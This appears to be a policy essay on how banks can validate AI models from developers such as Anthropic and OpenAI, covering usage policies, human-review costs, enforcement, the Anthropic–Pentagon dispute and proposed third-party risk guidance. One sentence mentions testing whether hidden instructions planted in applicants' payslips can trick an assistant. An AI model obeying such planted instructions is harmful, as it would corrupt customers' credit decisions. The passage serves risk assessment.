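System cards and usage policies partly answer these questions. A system card is a report on how the developer tested a new AI model. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with the developer's models and what they may do only under certain conditions.

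| What the 2011 guidance told banks to get | What Anthropic and OpenAI typically publish | What a bank still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design and intended use | A broad description of the model | A purpose narrow enough to test |
| Test results | Scores on general tests and tests for dangerous abilities | Results on its own task |
| Limitations and assumptions | Known weaknesses, in general terms | How often they would affect its customers |
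| Problematic uses | Detailed lists of banned and high-risk uses | Very little |
| Development data | Broad categories, such as public web pages | A sample to compare with its own customers |
| Monitoring, with results for clients | Some reports on misuse | Evidence of whether the answers were right |

When developers state an intended use, they make it very broad. Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3 listed conversation, coding and working with text, which covers nearly everything a bank's staff might type. The card gave more helpful guidance on unintended uses, warning against relying on the models alone in high-stakes situations where a wrong answer could do harm.

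AI developers publish plenty of test results, but many of them concern hazards such as help with weapons or hacking. A bank can use some of these, such as results on whether hidden instructions can trick the model, which matter for an assistant that reads applicants' payslips. Hazard tests won't show whether the model writes good complaint letters, and the Oxford study of medical advice gives reason not to infer that from exam scores.

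Statements of limitations are often too vague to act on. OpenAI writes that it publishes what its systems "can and can't do", and Anthropic warns that its products "may not be suitable for all use cases". Anthropic's warning is true of any product, so it is of little use to a validator.

Developers do best on problematic uses, where their policies are more specific than the 2011 guidance required.

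### How a usage policy works

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends requests to its models, including through another company's product. It bans some uses outright, and the bans most relevant to a lender cover predatory lending, abusive debt collection, and scoring people's trustworthiness without their knowledge or consent.

Anthropic allows other uses with conditions. Its high-risk uses include recommending whether to approve a loan or what amount, rate or limit to set, and producing a credit score for such a decision. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it, and Anthropic's customer must tell the applicant that AI was involved. Similar conditions apply to diagnosing illnesses, recommending investments and screening job applicants.

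The review can be expensive. If the invented bank used Claude to recommend decisions on its 4,000 monthly card applications, and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 670 hours a month, which is more than four full-time staff could do. Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for loan approvals.

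Suppose the vendor of the bank's credit memo assistant built it on Claude. As approved in June, the assistant falls under an exemption for internal drafting and summarising. When it starts suggesting refusals in September, it is recommending credit decisions. Under Anthropic's policy in force since 12 November, the bank must then meaningfully review those recommendations and notify applicants, at least when the borrower is an individual such as a sole trader. The bank gives no notice because nobody there knows that the use has changed. Officers review the suggestions but follow most of them, and Anthropic doesn't define "meaningfully" precisely enough to settle whether their review qualifies.

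The exemption probably also covers the payslip reader, since it only passes an income figure to the scorecard. But a misread payslip can change an applicant's score, and the developer's terms don't require anyone to tell the applicant that AI was involved. A bank can therefore comply with the policy and still let an AI system influence its credit decisions without review.

A developer can also change its terms while a bank's use of the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* described an earlier version that applied the high-risk conditions only to output that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The current version has no such general limit, so an internal lending tool that was outside the conditions may now fall under them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the new version on 8 October, 35 days before it took effect. At half an hour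 each, checking 300 use cases against new terms would take one person 150 hours, or a month's work.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, describe the company's rules as "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations". A bank therefore can't treat OpenAI's permission as evidence that a use is lawful, let alone valid. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that, since the same date, services have needed OpenAI's approval to give other people direct access to its models. A company that only builds a model into its own app doesn't need this approval, so OpenAI might not review a product like the memo assistant before a bank buys it.

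### Detection and enforcement

Anthropic monitors how customers use its models. If it suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their account. Separate safeguards can block an answer as the model produces it, although Anthropic notes that a block doesn't necessarily mean the user broke the rules. Customers with a legitimate need, such as security testers and biologists, can apply for looser safeguards, and this application process is the closest a developer comes to a bank's review of an extension.

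Closing an account is a blunt way to enforce limits on a bank. If 40 use cases run through one account and one team breaks the rules, suspending the account stops all 40. The 2011 guidance advised banks to have a contingency plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable, and to keep as much knowledge of the model in-house as they could. The vendor section of the 2026 text omits both recommendations. Banks should still follow them, because they can suddenly lose access to a vendor's model.

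Published enforcement figures are most detailed for the worst abuse. OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. Abuse almost certainly didn't rise nearly eighty-fold, because OpenAI had more users, offered more ways to upload images and had expanded its capacity to review reports.

Developers also describe individual cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel. The campaign seems to have reached few people. Such reports show how people misuse AI models, but like the reports on banking disasters, they include only what someone noticed.

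The number of accounts a developer closes, like a bank's count of unapproved uses, depends on how hard it looks for violations. To interpret that number, an outsider would need to know how many accounts the developer checked and what share of violations it missed. The developer could estimate that share by having people read a random sample of the conversations its software did not flag. Even then, it would struggle to count cases like the memo assistant, where the violation depends on what a loan officer does after reading the answer.

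### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026, a dispute over how far a developer can limit a customer's uses reached the courts. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Defense Department but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When they couldn't agree, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

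The government's main argument is that the military shouldn't have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Eastman (2026) treats this as the central point of the case in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative legal blog. Another argument for the government's position is democratic, since voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but not a company's managers.

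Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for each restriction. It argued that today's AI models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, a claim about fitness for purpose that better models and tests could overturn. Its objection to mass surveillance is about people's rights and about laws written before AI could combine so much personal data, so it would remain even if Claude did the job perfectly.

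Banks can make the same distinction. If a developer forbids a use because its model makes too many mistakes, the bank's own test results may be grounds for an exception. If the developer objects to the use itself, more testing won't help, and the bank has to accept the restriction or buy from someone else.

The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August, a federal judge in California permanently blocked the government's measures against Anthropic. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the label "unlawful retaliation". But the ruling left the department free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

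Anthropic also lost a narrower case in Washington. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported on 25 September that the federal appeals court there had upheld the supply-chain risk label, with one judge dissenting, and that Anthropic was considering its options.

Neither ruling gives a customer the right to use a model in ways its developer forbids. Anthropic's current policy allows it to negotiate different limits with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, but doesn't mention a similar arrangement for banks. A bank's approved use can therefore be narrower than the developer's terms but not wider. The register entry for each use case should list the terms that apply.

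### What each side can see

A developer may see the memo assistant's prompts and drafts, but it can't see whether the officer read the rest of the file, whether the bank refused the loan or whether the borrower would have repaid. Developers could learn more by storing and reading more of their customers' requests, but these requests contain people's incomes and debts, which a bank has good reasons to keep private.

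The bank can follow a decision to its outcome, but it knows little about the model. It usually can't inspect the training data, and it may notice an update only when the answers change. It also sees too few cases to find rare faults. If a fault affects one draft in 10,000, a bank that produces 400 drafts a month will see it about once every two years. A developer whose customers produce five million similar drafts a month will have about 500 examples a month, but it may not recognise any of them as mistakes because it doesn't know what the borrowers' documents showed.

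This suggests giving each duty to whoever has the information.

| Subject | Developer's duty | Deployer's duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General abilities and hazards | Test each version and publish the results | Rule out models that are clearly unsuitable |
| Unsuitable uses | List them and give the reason for each | Copy the relevant ones into the register |
| Fitness for one task | Say which tasks it has tested, and on whom | Test the task with its own staff and data |
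| Updates | Give notice and keep the old version available for a time | Retest before switching |
| Effects on decisions | Provide logs and controls | Monitor decisions and outcomes |
| Rare faults | Combine reports and warn every customer | Report mistakes to the developer |

Developers already do parts of this. Anthropic, for instance, asks users to report inaccurate or biased answers. Giving the reason for each restriction would take little effort and would show a bank which restrictions might change in light of its own evidence. The duty to keep old versions available is more expensive, since the developer has to run several models at once, and it could leave customers on a version with a known security flaw. Keeping old versions available for 90 days, with an exception for urgent repairs, would give most banks time to retest.

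A developer can't list every unsuitable use of a general-purpose model, but it can say what it has tested. Credit bureaus set a poor precedent by selling reports to employers without evidence that the reports predicted job performance. A developer can also use restrictions to protect itself. If its terms forbid every risky use, it shifts the blame to customers while still collecting their fees, and under the EU's AI Act such a restriction can also move legal duties to the bank.

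### The proposed guidance on third parties

A bank can try to write these duties into its contracts, but how hard it tries will depend partly on its supervisors. On 11 September 2026, the three federal bank regulators and the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, proposed new guidance on managing risks from outside suppliers. It would replace their 2023 guidance. They later extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal matters more for AI now that the model guidance excludes generative AI.

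Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the proposal would loosen the current approach. The proposal omits the 2023 guidance's lists of what to consider when negotiating a contract and monitoring a supplier. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, and departing from the guidance wouldn't in itself lead to supervisory action. The bank would remain liable for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking activities.

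The agencies' proposed definition of a higher-risk supplier fits AI badly. It covers suppliers whose disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law or materially harm the bank's finances. This works for a payment processor, but the memo assistant does harm while running normally. If its vendor shut down tomorrow, the loan officers would go back to their old template and the unapproved suggestions would stop, so the vendor would not seem higher-risk under this definition. Under the proposal, banks would also consider the size and likelihood of any harm from the relationship, which a careful bank could read as covering misuse. The agencies could fix the problem by adding "or misused" to the definition.

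The agencies would also let banks skip extensive inventories of low-risk suppliers, such as those that help with clerical work. This is sensible for a paper-shredding company, but a bank might put a drafting tool in the same category and then have no record to update when the vendor adds a feature that rates applicants.

Under the proposal, when a newer supplier can't share everything a bank asks for, the bank could decide whether other factors make up for this. If an AI developer won't describe its training data, the bank's own tests on past loan files would be a good substitute, but the developer's reputation would not.

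The main argument for the change is that the 2023 guidance discouraged banks from working with newer companies and encouraged box-ticking. Many banks can't get the information anyway. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports that regulators found a lack of openness even among some core providers, the companies that run banks' main account systems. A small bank that can't get answers from its core provider is unlikely to get them from a large AI developer.

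Banks could have more influence over AI developers if they made requests together. The proposal would let them rely on joint reviews of suppliers, and the FDIC wants an independent body to help certify that suppliers meet federal guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). If 500 banks each spent 100 hours reviewing the same developer, they would use 50,000 hours in total. One shared review of 500 hours, plus 20 hours at each bank to apply it, would take 10,500 hours. The shared review could check the developer's security, how it notifies banks of updates, and its general tests, but each bank would still have to test the model on its own loan files.
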